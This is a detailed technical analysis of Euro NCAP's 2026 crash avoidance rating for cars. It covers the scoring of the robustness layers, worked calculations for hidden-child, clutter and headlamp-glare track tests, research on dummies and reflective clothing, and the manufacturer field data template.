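Euro NCAP added the layers after finding that small changes to its tests could have large effects. In Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four-pronged shake-up*, Adriano Palao, Euro NCAP's technical manager for driver assistance, gives the examples of moving the car slightly to one side or placing another car next to the target. He concluded that some manufacturers had tuned their systems to the tests, while others had taken a thorough approach.

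There are 13 layers for frontal collisions. The first five in the table are "Decision & Control" layers, which mainly test how the car decides and reacts, and the other eight are perception layers. The last column gives the total points available for each layer across all 21 frontal scenarios in the July 2026 protocol, using the formula below.

| Layer | What changes | How Euro NCAP checks it | Most it can earn, of 60 |
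|---|---|---|---|
| Driver input | A person controls the car instead of a robot | Track test | 0.66 |
| Target speed | The other road user is slightly faster or slower | Track test | 0.55 |
| Target acceleration | The vehicle ahead brakes harder or more gently | Track test | 0.04 |
| Starting position | The target starts closer or follows a shifted path | Track test | 0.33 |
| Direction | The target stands or moves at an angle | Track test | 0.14 |
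| Target type | For example, a lorry instead of a car | Field data | 0.75 |
| Target appearance | Different colour, shape or accessories | Field data | 0.75 |
| Bad weather | Rain, fog, dirt, ice or moisture | Field data | 0.75 |
| Darkness | 1 lux in scenarios otherwise run only by day | Field data; track test on request | 0.66 |
| Low sun | Glare in daytime scenarios | Field data | 0.75 |
| Headlamp glare | A stationary car's headlamps in the next lane | Field data; track test on request | 0.09 |
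| Clutter | Signs, bins or other road users nearby | Field data; track test on request | 0.49 |
| Obstruction | A different arrangement of parked vehicles | Field data; track test on request | 0.05 |

"On request" means at the request of Euro NCAP's secretariat. The on-request option for clutter does not cover pedestrians and cyclists travelling ahead of the car in the same direction.

The perception layers account for about 4.3 of the 6 robustness points, so a manufacturer can earn more than two thirds of them without a routine track test.

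Euro NCAP assesses performance in darkness, headlamp glare and clutter, but in bad weather and low sun the layer's definition requires only that the function be available. A system that still detects and classifies road users in fog at only half its normal distance could meet that definition. Palao and colleagues confirm that the perception layers allow some loss of performance as long as the function keeps operating.

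### How predictions become points

Before testing begins, the manufacturer predicts a result for every combination in the grid, expressed as a colour. In most scenarios, the colour depends on how fast the car is going relative to the target when it hits it. The bands for a car that starts at 60 km/h and approaches a stationary motorcycle are:

| Colour | Impact speed | Points per combination, standard range |
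|---|---|---|
| Green | No impact | 1 |
| Yellow | Up to 10 km/h | 0.75 |
| Orange | Over 10 and up to 20 km/h | 0.5 |
| Brown | Over 20 and up to 30 km/h | 0.25 |
| Red | Over 30 km/h | 0 |

The standard-range score is the average over all combinations multiplied by the points available. Turning and junction scenarios use only green and red, because the car either avoids the collision or does not.

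Scoring in the extended range is more lenient on each result but stricter on the total. Every colour except red earns full credit for its combination, but the manufacturer gets no points if the car earns less than half of the available credit. It gets 50% of the points for at least half, 75% for at least three quarters, and all the points only for full credit.

Manufacturers can base their predictions on simulations that follow Euro NCAP's rules, or state them without evidence, which the protocol calls a "self-claim". The laboratory then checks three to five randomly chosen combinations from the standard range of each scenario and two from the extended range. It skips any that the manufacturer predicted would be red.

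Because results vary between laboratories, a prediction still counts as correct if the impact speed is within 2 km/h of the predicted band. If a car falls short of the prediction in an ordinary test, the manufacturer can pay for two more runs, and the car must pass both.

A manufacturer keeps 67% of the score when its car passes two of three standard-range tests. When the car passes only one, the manufacturer keeps 33% if it used simulation and nothing if it relied on a self-claim. Simulation therefore gives a scoring advantage only when the manufacturer's predictions are partly wrong.

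Some combinations, including every test with a car approaching head-on, are too dangerous for routine testing or too fast for the equipment that moves the target. Euro NCAP selects from these at random, and the manufacturer supplies simulations or results from its own track. Head-on scenarios are worth 5 points, so manufacturers' own evidence affects the score outside the perception layers too.

### What happens when a layer fails

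A scenario earns robustness points only if the car scores at least half of the available points in its standard range. Each layer that applies to the scenario then has the same value:

robustness score = robustness points for the scenario × layers claimed ÷ layers that apply

For each scenario, Euro NCAP randomly selects one of the Decision & Control layers that the manufacturer has claimed. The laboratory applies it to all the standard-range tests. If the car does worse than predicted in a test, the layer fails for that scenario. The laboratory then repeats that test and runs the remaining ones without the layer, so the failure does not lower the standard-range score.

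A layer that fails in two scenarios with the same type of road user, such as pedestrians, counts as failing in every scenario with that type. Even then, a car that fails the driver-input layer in all the scenarios with other cars loses only 0.24 points out of 100 for Crash Avoidance.

The tests may also miss a weakness. In the scenario with an adult crossing from the near side, four Decision & Control layers apply. If the manufacturer claims all four, each has a one-in-four chance of being tested, and the three that aren't selected earn their points without a test in that scenario. A manufacturer therefore has good reason to claim any layer that its car might pass.

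The pass mark varies by layer. The car must generally match its predicted colour with the layer present. But under the detailed conditions, any result except red passes for several harder changes, including darkness, headlamp glare and a pedestrian who walks 3 km/h faster. The same colour bands apply to crossing pedestrians, so a car that normally avoids a pedestrian at 60 km/h could hit the pedestrian at 30 km/h in headlamp glare and still meet the condition.

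Euro NCAP also has some safeguards against cars that brake too readily. If a car slows by more than 35 km/h before a head-on collision, the manufacturer must show that the system rarely brakes unnecessarily in normal driving, and Euro NCAP may test this with harmless situations. Its staff also watch for false interventions during road drives. In extraordinary cases, Euro NCAP can withhold a star rating from a car that drivers would find unacceptable.

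### An example with a stationary car ahead

The CCRs scenario, in which the test car approaches a stationary car, is worth 1.5 points: 1.2 for the standard range, 0.15 for the extended range and 0.15 for robustness. The grid has eight speeds and seven impact positions. Up to 50 km/h the car must brake by itself. From 60 to 80 km/h the manufacturer may rely on the collision warning instead, and a robot presses the brake 1.2 seconds after the warning to imitate a driver's reaction.

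Eight layers apply: driver input, direction, target type, appearance, bad weather, darkness, low sun and clutter. Each is worth 0.15 ÷ 8, or about 0.019 points. A manufacturer can therefore earn at most 0.019 points in this scenario by showing that its system remains available in rain, fog, dirt, ice and moisture.

Suppose a car earns 90% of the standard-range score, avoids red in 80% of the extended range, and has valid claims for six of the eight layers:

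| Part | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard range | 90% × 1.2 | 1.08 |
| Extended range | 80% of the credit, which pays 75% × 0.15 | 0.1125 |
| Robustness | 6 ÷ 8 × 0.15 | 0.1125 |
| Total | | 1.305 |

If the laboratory selects the direction layer and the car fails, the total falls by 0.019 points. If the car fails one of its three ordinary tests and the extra runs do not reverse the result, the standard-range score drops from 1.08 to about 0.72, a loss about 19 times as large. An engineer with time to fix only one of these problems would therefore fix the one that appears in ideal conditions.

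### What bad weather is worth in total

The weather layer applies to every frontal scenario. With cars and motorcycles, its value ranges from 0.019 points when the vehicle ahead is stationary to 0.094 points (0.75 ÷ 8) when another vehicle crosses at a junction. The total for all 11 car and motorcycle scenarios is about 0.52 of 40 points.

The next table gives the calculation for pedestrians.

| Scenario | Robustness points | Layers that apply | Value of the weather layer |
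|---|---|---|---|
| Adult walking ahead in the same direction | 0.25 | 7 | 0.036 |
| Adult crossing as the car turns | 0.25 | 9 | 0.028 |
| Adult crossing from the near side | 0.125 | 10 | 0.0125 |
| Adult crossing from the far side | 0.125 | 10 | 0.0125 |
| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 0.25 | 10 | 0.025 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.113 |

The five cyclist scenarios have the same points and numbers of layers as the pedestrian scenarios, so their weather layers also total 0.113 points. Together, the pedestrian and cyclist weather layers are worth about 0.23 of 20 points.

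Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions Protocol* (2026) also gives 1.5 of its 20 points to robustness. Bad weather is one of four layers when the car drifts towards the edge of the road, and is worth 0.125 points there. For the scenarios with cars and motorcycles, the protocol states that eight layers apply but marks only seven. With eight layers, bad weather is worth another 0.125 points, for a total of 0.25; with seven, the total is 0.27.

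The 2026 rating has no robustness layers for low-speed collisions, so performance in bad weather is worth about 1 point (0.52 + 0.23 + 0.25) of the 100 for Crash Avoidance. By comparison, a manufacturer can earn 3 points for lane support that responds to whether the driver is paying attention.

The robustness layers are worth few points, but the main grids also test some kinds of degraded sensing. They include pedestrians at night, worth about 3.4 points, and road users hidden by parked vehicles, worth 16.5. The two figures overlap because one scenario has a hidden child at night. A car that cannot handle darkness or obstruction therefore loses many more points than it would in the robustness layers alone. Rain, fog, dirt and low sun appear only in the layers.

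### Whether the weight is too low

Palao and colleagues concede that a car with limited robustness, meaning it copes poorly with unusual conditions, can still reach a "moderate to good overall rating" through strong results in baseline scenarios.

The robustness layers are worth 7.5 points in total, 6 for frontal collisions and 1.5 for lane departures. A car that earns none of these points can still score 92.5 in Crash Avoidance, which is 22.5 points above the five-star threshold for 2026 and 12.5 above the threshold for 2027. The weather layer can change a car's star rating only if the car is very close to a threshold, and even then surplus points from a neighbouring stage may make up the shortfall.

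Palao and colleagues reply that Euro NCAP is introducing robustness gradually. Their early research covered more variations than laboratories could repeat reliably or manufacturers could reasonably prepare for. Starting small keeps testing manageable, gives the industry a predictable timetable and lets Euro NCAP learn from the results before expanding the requirements. Euro NCAP assessed more than 120 vehicles in 2025, so a few years of testing at that rate should show which layers separate good systems from poor ones.

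This is a reasonable defence of the low weight for weather. Euro NCAP cannot yet check those claims on a track, so a higher weight would make the star rating depend more on evidence that manufacturers collect themselves. The defence is less convincing for the Decision & Control layers, which laboratories already test and which are worth only 1.7 of the 60 points for frontal collisions. In Euro NCAP's early research, these layers also reduced performance more often than the perception layers did.

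Instead of raising the weight of the track-tested layers, Euro NCAP could set a minimum for them, as it does elsewhere in the rating. A car that reaches all the five-star thresholds still gets only four stars if certain body regions of a crash-test dummy are rated red. A car must also score at least 10 of the 20 points for cushioning pedestrians and cyclists in an impact before it can earn any points for avoiding them in frontal collisions. A minimum for the track-tested layers would stop a manufacturer from ignoring them.

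Readers can tell little about robustness from the headline scores in the first results under the new scheme. In Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety*, the BMW iX3 received 83% for Crash Avoidance and five stars. It could have earned that 83% with anywhere from zero to the full 7.5 robustness points. Euro NCAP refers readers to a separate datasheet for the detailed breakdown. Its summary of the iX3 praises the "robustness of the protection it offered", but that phrase refers to how well the car protects occupants of different sizes in different crashes, not to its sensors.

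In a second group of results on 2 September, Euro NCAP (2026) gave five stars to the AION UT, Geely E2 and Leapmotor B05, and to the CUPRA Raval when fitted with an optional safety pack. The stars don't show buyers how these cars cope with rain or glare. Publishing the accepted and failed layers for each car would help them more than a small change in the overall score.

### Plans for 2029

Euro NCAP's next major revision is due in 2029. Palao and colleagues expect future versions to give robustness more weight but do not say how much. If Euro NCAP doubled the value of every layer, bad weather would still be worth only about 2 of 100 points. Euro NCAP also plans to extend the layers to low-speed collisions.

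A larger change would replace fixed test points with continuous ranges. A manufacturer would declare, for example, the speeds, impact positions and angles at which its system works, and Euro NCAP could test anywhere within those limits. In *Euro NCAP to stop automakers ‘gaming’ crash tests with real-world testing*, Smy reports that Euro NCAP's secretary general, Michiel van Ratingen, calls this "domain definition". The aim is to stop manufacturers from improving a car only at the test points where it can score.

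Continuous ranges of speed and movement would make such tuning harder, but weather is more difficult to control. Palao and colleagues suggest adding light and weather to these ranges later, and using more simulation and road testing to cover them. They also want to rely less on manufacturers' data.

Euro NCAP has already begun road testing on a small scale. According to Smy, it uses road tests in 2026 to assess how well cars recognise speed signs, and in 2029 it will extend them to other driver assistance systems, with test drivers covering long distances in varied conditions. These drives would expose cars to real rain, low sun and dirt, and could show when a function switches itself off or brakes for no reason. To test safely whether a car stops for a pedestrian in fog, Euro NCAP would still need a dummy on a track or a simulation accurate enough to replace it.

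## Testing hidden, cluttered and badly lit road users on the track

Laboratories use soft dummies on a closed track to test whether a car stops for a pedestrian, because testing this on a public road would be unsafe. They start with as plain a track as possible, so that every car faces the same task. They then add one difficulty at a time, such as a parked car, a lamp post or oncoming headlamps, and see whether the result changes.

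### A day on the test track

Before the track tests, Euro NCAP requires the car to have new tyres of the original make and model and a load of 200 kg, including the driver and instruments. The laboratory sets the timing of the warning and braking to the middle option. If the manufacturer asks, staff drive the car for up to 100 km in ordinary traffic to calibrate its sensors. They condition the brakes with 23 stops, the last three hard enough to trigger the anti-lock system, and may make up to ten runs at the system's lowest working speed to check that it functions.

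Euro NCAP requires a dry track, clear air, bright daylight and a plain background. The air temperature must be between 5 and 40 °C, and the wind must be below 10 m/s because gusts disturb the dummy. The car may not drive towards or away from direct sun, and no strong shadows may fall across the test area. Euro NCAP also rules out manhole covers and reflective studs near the car's path, and signs or bridges above it, because they can disturb the sensors. The surface must have a braking coefficient of at least 0.9, which corresponds to a deceleration of about 8.8 m/s². A collision on this track therefore points to late detection, a late decision or weak brakes rather than a slippery road.

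Robots steer the car and hold its speed while a low platform carries the dummy. Instruments record both positions at least 100 times a second, to within 3 centimetres. In most scenarios the run starts 4 seconds before the planned impact, and both the car and the dummy must stay within their tolerances until the car warns or brakes. To find when braking began, engineers locate the first moment the car decelerates at more than 3 m/s², then trace the recording back to where deceleration passed 1 m/s². The run ends when the car stops, touches the dummy or no longer shares a path with it. In junction tests with a motorcycle, the laboratory may program the robot to brake at the last moment that still keeps the car out of the motorcycle's path.

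In the driver-input robustness layer, a person replaces the robot. In tests where the car drives straight, the driver takes over the steering 4 seconds before the planned impact. The driver must not watch the dummy, and Euro NCAP suggests looking at a phone or the dashboard screen so that an instinctive reaction does not spoil the run.

### How long parked cars hide a child

In one scenario, a child steps out from behind two parked cars. Euro NCAP's bulletin on verification conditions gives enough distances to estimate how long the car has to react. The parked cars stand 1 metre to the side of the test car. The child crosses 1 metre in front of the nearer parked car at 5 km/h, or 1.39 metres per second. If the test car did not brake, the middle of its front would hit the child.

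Assume that the test car is 1.8 metres wide, that its sensor sits in the middle of its front, and that the parked cars stand in line. The edge of the parked cars is then 1.9 metres to the side of the sensor. The child comes into view on crossing the straight line that runs from the sensor past the corner of the nearer parked car. With speeds in metres per second, this happens at:

time before impact = 1.9 ÷ child's speed + 1 ÷ car's speed

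For a car at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s), the result is 1.37 + 0.09 = 1.46 seconds, and the car is 16.2 metres away. If full braking starts half a second after detection and slows the car at 9 m/s², the car needs 12.4 metres to stop, leaving 3.8 metres to spare. The software could therefore take another third of a second to recognise the child and still prevent the collision.

The table extends the calculation to other speeds and to an impact position of 25%, where the child has walked only a quarter of the way across the car's front. It assumes that the software detects the child as soon as half of the body is in view.

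| Car speed | Impact position | Child in view before impact | Distance at that moment | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 50% | 1.46 s | 16.2 m | 12.4 m | Stops with 3.8 m to spare |
| 50 km/h | 50% | 1.44 s | 20.0 m | 17.7 m | Stops with 2.3 m to spare |
| 60 km/h | 50% | 1.43 s | 23.8 m | 23.8 m | Only just stops |
| 40 km/h | 25% | 1.16 s | 12.9 m | 12.4 m | Stops with 0.5 m to spare |
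| 50 km/h | 25% | 1.14 s | 15.8 m | 17.7 m | Hits the child at 21 km/h |
| 60 km/h | 25% | 1.12 s | 18.7 m | 23.8 m | Hits the child at 34 km/h |

The time in view hardly depends on the car's speed, because it is mostly the time the child takes to walk from the edge of the parked cars to the point of impact. The stopping distance, however, grows quickly with speed. At the 25% position and 50 km/h, even immediate detection would not prevent a collision under these assumptions. This agrees with Euro NCAP's own research, in which Palao and colleagues saw most systems perform steadily until the time became short. One configuration that caused trouble was a hidden pedestrian with the impact planned at 25% of the car's width.

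The formula also shows which variations make the test harder. If the child moves at 8 km/h instead of 5, the time in view falls from 1.46 to 0.95 seconds, and a car at 40 km/h hits the child at about 21 km/h even if it detects the child immediately. Reducing the child's starting distance from 4 metres to 3 makes much less difference, because the child comes into view only about 2 metres from the point of impact and the missing metre is hidden behind the parked cars. For an adult who crosses in full view, the same change shortens the visible walk by a quarter.

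Reversing the order of the parked cars does not change the sight line past the corner, but it affects what a camera can see over them. In the standard layout, the car nearest the child is a small family car with a bonnet 1 to 1.5 metres long and a front edge 65 to 85 centimetres high. The child dummy is about 1.15 metres tall, so its head can appear above the bonnet roughly a tenth of a second before the rest of its body. In the reversed layout, the car nearest the child is a small SUV between 1.5 and 1.8 metres tall. Its bonnet is usually higher, which shortens or removes this early view of the head.

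Another layout moves the first parked car to the far side of the child's path, so the child walks through a 1.3-metre gap between the two vehicles. The child still crosses 1 metre in front of the vehicle that blocks the view, so the time is unchanged. But the camera now has to distinguish the child from a dark car directly behind them.

For cyclists, the bulletin replaces the usual parked vehicles with a wall 8.5 metres long and high enough to hide the rider completely. The wall stands 3.25 metres from the side of the test car and 3.75 metres from the cyclist's path. By the same method, a cyclist at 10 km/h comes into view about 1.8 seconds before impact with a car at 40 km/h. This is more time than in the child scenario because the wall is farther from the test car than the parked cars are. The test checks whether the system can detect far enough to the side and react to a cyclist who appears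 all at once.

In the standard range, laboratories also hide crossing cars and motorcycles behind three vehicles parked beside the test car's path. The parked vehicles are 2 metres from the path if the crossing vehicle comes from the near side and 5.5 metres from it if the crossing vehicle comes from the far side. In the extended range, the crossing vehicle is in full view.

### Poles, bins and bystanders

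The bulletin's clutter layouts add everyday street objects near the pedestrian. The table lists the main ones for an adult crossing from the near side. The test is otherwise the ordinary one at the 25% impact position.

| Added object | Distance from the middle of the car's path | Position along the road |
|---|---|---|
| Street lamp post, 23 cm thick | 2.5 m | 1–1.5 m before the adult's path |
| Traffic light post, 12 cm thick | 2.5 m | 1–1.5 m before |
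| Signpost, 7 cm thick | 2.5 m | 1–1.5 m before |
| Bin or electrical cabinet | 2.5 m | 1–1.5 m before |
| Standing pedestrian | 2.5 m | 1–1.5 m before |
| Two parked bicycles, 1 m apart | 2.5 m | Nearer one 1–1.5 m before |
| Four bollards, 1 m apart | 2.25 m | Last one 1–1.5 m before |
| Dark SUV | 1 m from the side of the car | 1.5–2.5 m beyond |

The post thicknesses come from the VERDAS project's study of crash sites, in which Petersson and colleagues sorted the posts they found into these three groups.

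A thin post can't hide an adult, but it can block part of the car's view at a bad time. With the car at 40 km/h and the post 1.25 metres before the adult's path, the post passes in front of the middle of the adult's body about 1.6 seconds before impact. A car that needs 12.4 metres to stop must detect the adult no later than 1.1 seconds before impact. The post therefore divides the image half a second before that deadline, when the software should be establishing where the person is going.

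A lamp post covers any one point on the body for about a sixth of a second and a signpost for about a twentieth. A good tracker continues the adult's path across such a gap, while a poor one loses the adult and has to start again, which uses up much of the remaining time. The software may also confuse the walking adult with the standing pedestrian as one passes behind the other, and assign the standing pedestrian's speed to the walking adult.

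The SUV beyond the adult's path gives the camera a dark background and the radar a strong echo, but it never comes between the car and the adult.

When the adult dummy comes from the far side, the objects stand on a traffic island 1.2 metres wide and include a standing pedestrian, a traffic light post and a signpost with two signs. Laboratories can mount the signs with their lowest edge at 1.45 or 1.75 metres. The dummy is about 1.8 metres tall, so the lower signs can cover its head, while the higher ones leave almost all of it visible. Comparing results at the two heights shows whether a detector relies heavily on the head.

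The layouts for cyclists came later. Euro NCAP's October 2025 bulletin described obstruction only for pedestrians, and the July 2026 version added the wall. A second Swedish project developed variations for cyclists. Vinnova's *VErification methods for Robust Driver Assist System performance 2 (VERDAS 2)* reports that Euro NCAP included the project's proposals in the 2026 protocol and plans to include them in 2029. In the current clutter layouts, a lamp post or traffic light stands 3.5 to 4 metres before the cyclist's path, or a dark SUV stands behind the cyclist.

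### Darkness and oncoming headlamps

Euro NCAP's main pedestrian tests at night use two kinds of lighting. When the pedestrian crosses the road, street lamps are on and the car uses low beams. When the pedestrian walks along the road ahead of the car, there are no street lamps, and the car uses low beams unless automatic high beams are standard equipment. The second test is closer to driving on a country road, and the high-beam exception gives manufacturers a reason to fit better headlamps as well as cameras.

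A robustness layer lowers the light to 1 lux for scenarios that otherwise take place only by day, most of which involve cars, motorcycles and cyclists. The target must carry realistic lighting, so a camera can detect its lamps instead of its outline. This makes the test fair, because most vehicles have lights at night, but a good result with a lit target does not show that the camera could detect an unlit one.

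Low beams matter even when a car brakes. Witmer, Kidd and Graci (2026), in *Characterization of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Acceleration in Modern Light Vehicles*, studied how hard cars brake for a pedestrian. Among the runs that ended in a collision, they associate night tests on low beams with gentler braking and the highest impact speeds, while daytime runs involved harder braking and lower impact speeds. Gentler braking is easier on the people in the car but worse for the pedestrian. The pattern is consistent with cars detecting the pedestrian later at night, though a car could also brake gently because its software assigns the detection a lower confidence.

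The tests for headlamp glare add a stationary car in the next lane, facing the test car with its low beams on. It stands 1.5 to 2.5 metres beyond the pedestrian's path, and the street lamps stay on. The two versions of the test differ in difficulty. In one, an adult runs from the far side at 8 km/h and passes in front of the stationary car. In the other, the adult comes from the near side and reaches the test car's path without passing in front of the stationary car's lamps.

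The first version is demanding because the camera must detect a dark figure against two bright headlamps in time for the car to stop. This calculation assumes that the centres of the two cars' paths are 3.5 metres apart, and that the headlamps are 1.2 metres apart and 2 metres beyond the adult's path. With the test car at 40 km/h, the adult passes in front of the first lamp about 1.7 seconds before impact and the second about 1.1 seconds before. The car can stop in time only if it detects the adult at least about 1.1 seconds before impact. The adult is therefore in front of or between the lamps for the last half second in which detection would be useful, and once the adult has left the glare, the car can no longer avoid the collision.

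The bulletin's test does not vary the height or brightness of the lamps, or put water on the windscreen to spread the light. The oncoming car is also stationary, whereas on a real road its headlamps would shift across the image and might dazzle the camera only briefly.

### How four cars reacted to small changes

Euro NCAP tried a wider range of changes on four cars before settling on the 2026 tests. Palao and colleagues identify the cars only by letters. In one scenario an adult crossed from the far side, and in the other a stationary car was ahead.

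For the crossing adult there were 14 changes:

- The researchers added a full or partial speed bump, a parked car, a roadside object, traffic cones, or a stopped car facing the other way.
- They dressed the dummy in a high-visibility jacket or a dark dress, stopped its legs from moving, or made it jog on the spot.
- They put a second pedestrian beside it, or hid part of it behind a stationary cyclist.
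- They made the test car weave by 0.2 or 0.4 metres.

For the stationary car, they added similar objects, made the test car weave, and turned the target by 45, 135 or 180 degrees.

They rated each change by the share of runs in which a car performed worse than in the ordinary test: none, fewer than half, more than half, or all.

Some cars that scored well in the ordinary test intervened much less after apparently minor changes, such as traffic cones along the car's path, a different arrangement of parked vehicles, or an object that hid part of the pedestrian. In one case, the change was a car parked on the near side, which hid nothing relevant because the cyclist approached from the far side. Other cars coped, so the failures do not show that the tasks were beyond current sensors.

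Palao and colleagues nevertheless report that changes in movement generally did more harm than changes in what the sensors saw. Changes in the target's speed, direction and starting position were the most damaging. This is plausible given the calculation for the hidden child, where a faster walk removes half a second that no sensor can recover. A lamp post leaves the total time unchanged and harms only a system that loses track of the pedestrian.

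The published evidence for this ranking is thin. Of the 20 changes or groups of changes in their overview, only the three that made the test car weave count as changes in decision and control. None alters the target's speed or starting position. They cite Petersson and colleagues for the more general finding, but that paper analyses crashes and leaves out the project's track tests. The overview also classifies a turned target as a change in perception, while the 2026 protocol puts direction under decision and control, so the ranking depends partly on how the tests are sorted.

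The VERDAS team compared ordinary crossing tests with its proposed variations on three systems already on the market. In its summary for Vinnova, the team reported that the environment had the greatest effect on the pedestrian scenarios. This need not contradict Euro NCAP's result, because VERDAS concentrated on posts, bins and obstructions, and its cars may have been particularly sensitive to them. The two programmes covered only seven cars or systems between them, so a single unusual design can change how the factors rank.

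Both sets of tests are better evidence for the narrower point that a car's result in the plain test does not reliably predict its result when an object appears beside the road, and that the size of the drop varies greatly from car to car. Palao and colleagues describe their work as exploratory and qualitative, and its scale explains why. A car that performs worse in all its runs would get the same rating whether it brakes slightly later or does not brake at all.

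The 2026 track tests omit several of the changes. The bulletin includes no cones or speed bumps, although cones caused problems for some cars. Cones would be a good candidate for the next revision because roadworks are common and cones are cheap and easy to place accurately.

### High-visibility clothing and the limits of dummies

The routine track tests also don't vary the target's clothing, because Euro NCAP leaves the target's appearance to manufacturers' field data. Research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety suggests that clothing matters at night. Kidd and Spivey drove three 2023 models towards an adult dummy at 25 mph (40 km/h), varying its clothing and the road lighting. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs, the Mazda CX-5 hit it in 88%, and the Subaru Forester hit it once.

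These percentages combine all the outfits and light levels, so they measure the cars' overall performance at night rather than the effect of reflective clothing alone. The institute also concluded that clothing with reflective strips, which helps human drivers notice a person, can make that person harder for some systems to detect. One possible reason is that the strips reflect so much headlamp light that the camera records a few bright bars and little of the body between them. Software trained to recognise a person's outline may not identify those bars as a person. This could affect roadworkers, who wear such clothing, often at night and close to traffic.

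The Forester's result shows that a production car could handle these conditions, but three models are too few to show how common the weakness is. The American Automobile Association's improved night-time results in 2025 suggest that newer cars may do better.

In tests with unusual clothing, the software may also fail to recognise the dummy as a person for reasons that would not apply to a real one. A dummy has simplified legs, a smooth face and a fixed posture, and it stands on a platform. If the software only just recognises the dummy in ordinary clothes, a jacket with reflective strips may be enough to prevent recognition, even though the software would still recognise a real person in the same jacket.

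The opposite error is also possible. Laboratories may use only approved targets, and the adult and child dummies follow an ISO standard, so every car is tested against the same shapes. A manufacturer can therefore train its software on thousands of images of a dummy. The car would then recognise the dummy from a few details in conditions where it would miss a real person. Stopping the legs or adding a second dummy, as Euro NCAP did in its research, helps reveal this dependence on the dummy, because it remains familiar but behaves differently.

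Engineers can check how closely a dummy resembles a person by recording both with the same camera and radar, from the same distances and in the same light. The car does not need to brake. If the software detects both with equal confidence in plain clothes but not when both wear a reflective jacket, the track result for the jacket should be corrected or not counted. This check would be sensible before Euro NCAP gave points for a track test of clothing.

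### Known layouts and small errors

Publishing the layouts helps laboratories reproduce them, but it also lets manufacturers prepare for them. Palao told Auto Express that in a game with rules "you can find a trick to beat it". When Euro NCAP requests a track test of clutter with a crossing pedestrian or cyclist, it draws the layout at random from the bulletin. The bulletin has nine clutter layouts for the near-side adult and four for the far-side adult, so an engineer can practise all of them. The position of most objects can vary within a range of 0.5 metres, but a system trained on a bin 1 metre from the path will probably handle one at 1.5 metres.

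Keeping a set of layouts secret would make it harder to tune cars to the test. For example, the secretariat could choose a new object or combination each year and publish it only after the tests. Manufacturers would object that they could not design for an unknown requirement, and laboratories would have less time to check that the setup worked. Using only common street objects would answer much of the manufacturers' objection, since cars already have to deal with these on the road.

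Small errors in the setup can also change a result. For example, a car travelling at 40 km/h stops with half a metre to spare when the hidden child is at the 25% position. If staff park the obstructing cars 10 centimetres closer to the test car's path, the child comes into view 0.07 seconds later, when the car is only 12.1 metres away. The car needs 12.4 metres to stop, so it hits the child at about 9 km/h. Staff could easily overlook a difference of 10 centimetres, so two laboratories could report different results for identical cars without either having made a serious mistake.

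The parked vehicles add further variation. The small family car may be 1.3 to 1.5 metres tall and the SUV 1.5 to 1.8, so one laboratory's SUV may hide the child's head while another's does not. Using a standard screen or inflatable car could reduce this variation. But a screen reflects radar differently from a metal car, and reflections from real cars cause much of the difficulty in a real street.

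Repeating each run helps to distinguish a weak system from an unlucky setup only if staff also rebuild the scene between runs. Otherwise, a car parked in the wrong place causes the same error in every run. Measuring the position of every object, including stationary ones, would let engineers calculate how much time each test car had to react.

### Braking for people who would have waited

A system can do well in these tests by braking early, but in traffic it will then also brake for people who were not going to step out. In the earlier case, an adult crosses from the near side in full view, with the planned impact at the 25% position. A car at 40 km/h must trigger braking about 1.1 seconds before impact, when the adult is still 1.1 metres outside its path. At 60 km/h, it must do so 1.4 seconds before impact, when the adult is 1.5 metres outside. Most people can stop within that distance,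 and many do, because they slow down at the kerb to check for traffic.

Because the dummy never stops at the kerb, a manufacturer can score well with a system that assumes everyone walking towards the road will cross it. Its customers' cars may then brake suddenly beside busy pavements. Petersson and colleagues name two open problems for their scenarios: balancing correct and false activations, and knowing what the driver intends. A driver who has seen the pedestrian may already be slowing down or planning to pass with more room.

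Clutter makes it harder to tell from the result alone whether a system identified the danger correctly. In the layout with a standing pedestrian, that pedestrian is a dummy 1.6 metres from the side of a car 1.8 metres wide. An overcautious system may brake for the standing pedestrian, stop before it reaches the walking adult and get the same result as a system that correctly identified the danger. The laboratory could detect this by running the layout again with only the standing pedestrian. A good system would drive past, perhaps a little more slowly.

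The recordings allow an easier check where something hides the road user. With the car at 40 km/h, no part of the hidden child is in clear view until about 1.6 seconds before impact, even allowing for the head above the bonnet. A car that starts to brake hard 2 seconds before impact is therefore not reacting to a child it can see. It may be slowing down because parked cars can hide children, or it may have mistaken one of the parked cars for an obstacle in its path. Driving past the same parked cars without a child, and then past a row of cars with no gaps, would help to show which explanation is right.

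## Judging manufacturers' field data on weather, glare and dirt

Euro NCAP does not test cars on the track in rain, fog or low sun, or with dirty sensors. A car that performs poorly in these conditions can therefore lose points only if the manufacturer's own field data shows the weakness.

### How a layer earns points without a track test

Section 4.1.4 of Euro NCAP's frontal protocol requires the manufacturer to show that the function is available, meaning that it can detect and classify objects, "and/or" that it reaches a specific level of performance in the condition concerned. The evidence must come from real-world driving.

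Manufacturers report their field data on weather, glare and dirt in Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026), also known as Technical Bulletin CA 003. They tick a box for each combination of perception layer and road user that they claim, such as bad weather with pedestrians. If Euro NCAP accepts the evidence, the layer counts as claimed in the scoring formula.

The form has no separate boxes for scenarios. One tick for pedestrians in bad weather therefore appears to cover all five pedestrian scenarios.

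### The form, field by field

| Part of the form | What the manufacturer enters |
|---|---|
| General information | Model, other models with the same system, software version and date |
| Sensors | Type, function and position of each sensor, and anything that keeps it available, such as a heating panel |
| Claimed layers | Ticks for eight perception layers, with cars, motorcycles, cyclists, pedestrians and lane boundaries |
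| Methods | A description of up to five sources of evidence |
| Dataset | Distance driven, with percentages by road type, day or night, clear or cloudy sky, and dry, wet or snowy road |
| Performance | Detection rate, classification accuracy and false positive rate |
| Clips | At least three videos of 3 to 5 seconds for each claimed layer and road user, each with a short description |

The entry on heating is useful because a heated panel can clear ice and mist but not mud. The software version matters too, since an update can change what the car detects.

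The five sources of evidence differ in how much they can prove:

- A perception training dataset comes from drives that target particular road users and conditions.
- A field operational test follows a small number of fleet vehicles with data loggers through normal driving over a long period.
- A field test is a large campaign in which test drivers imitate ordinary users. Engineers can replay the recordings through later versions of the software.
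- Fleet insight is data from all customers' cars, including other models with the same system.
- Track testing covers situations that are rare or unsafe on the road.

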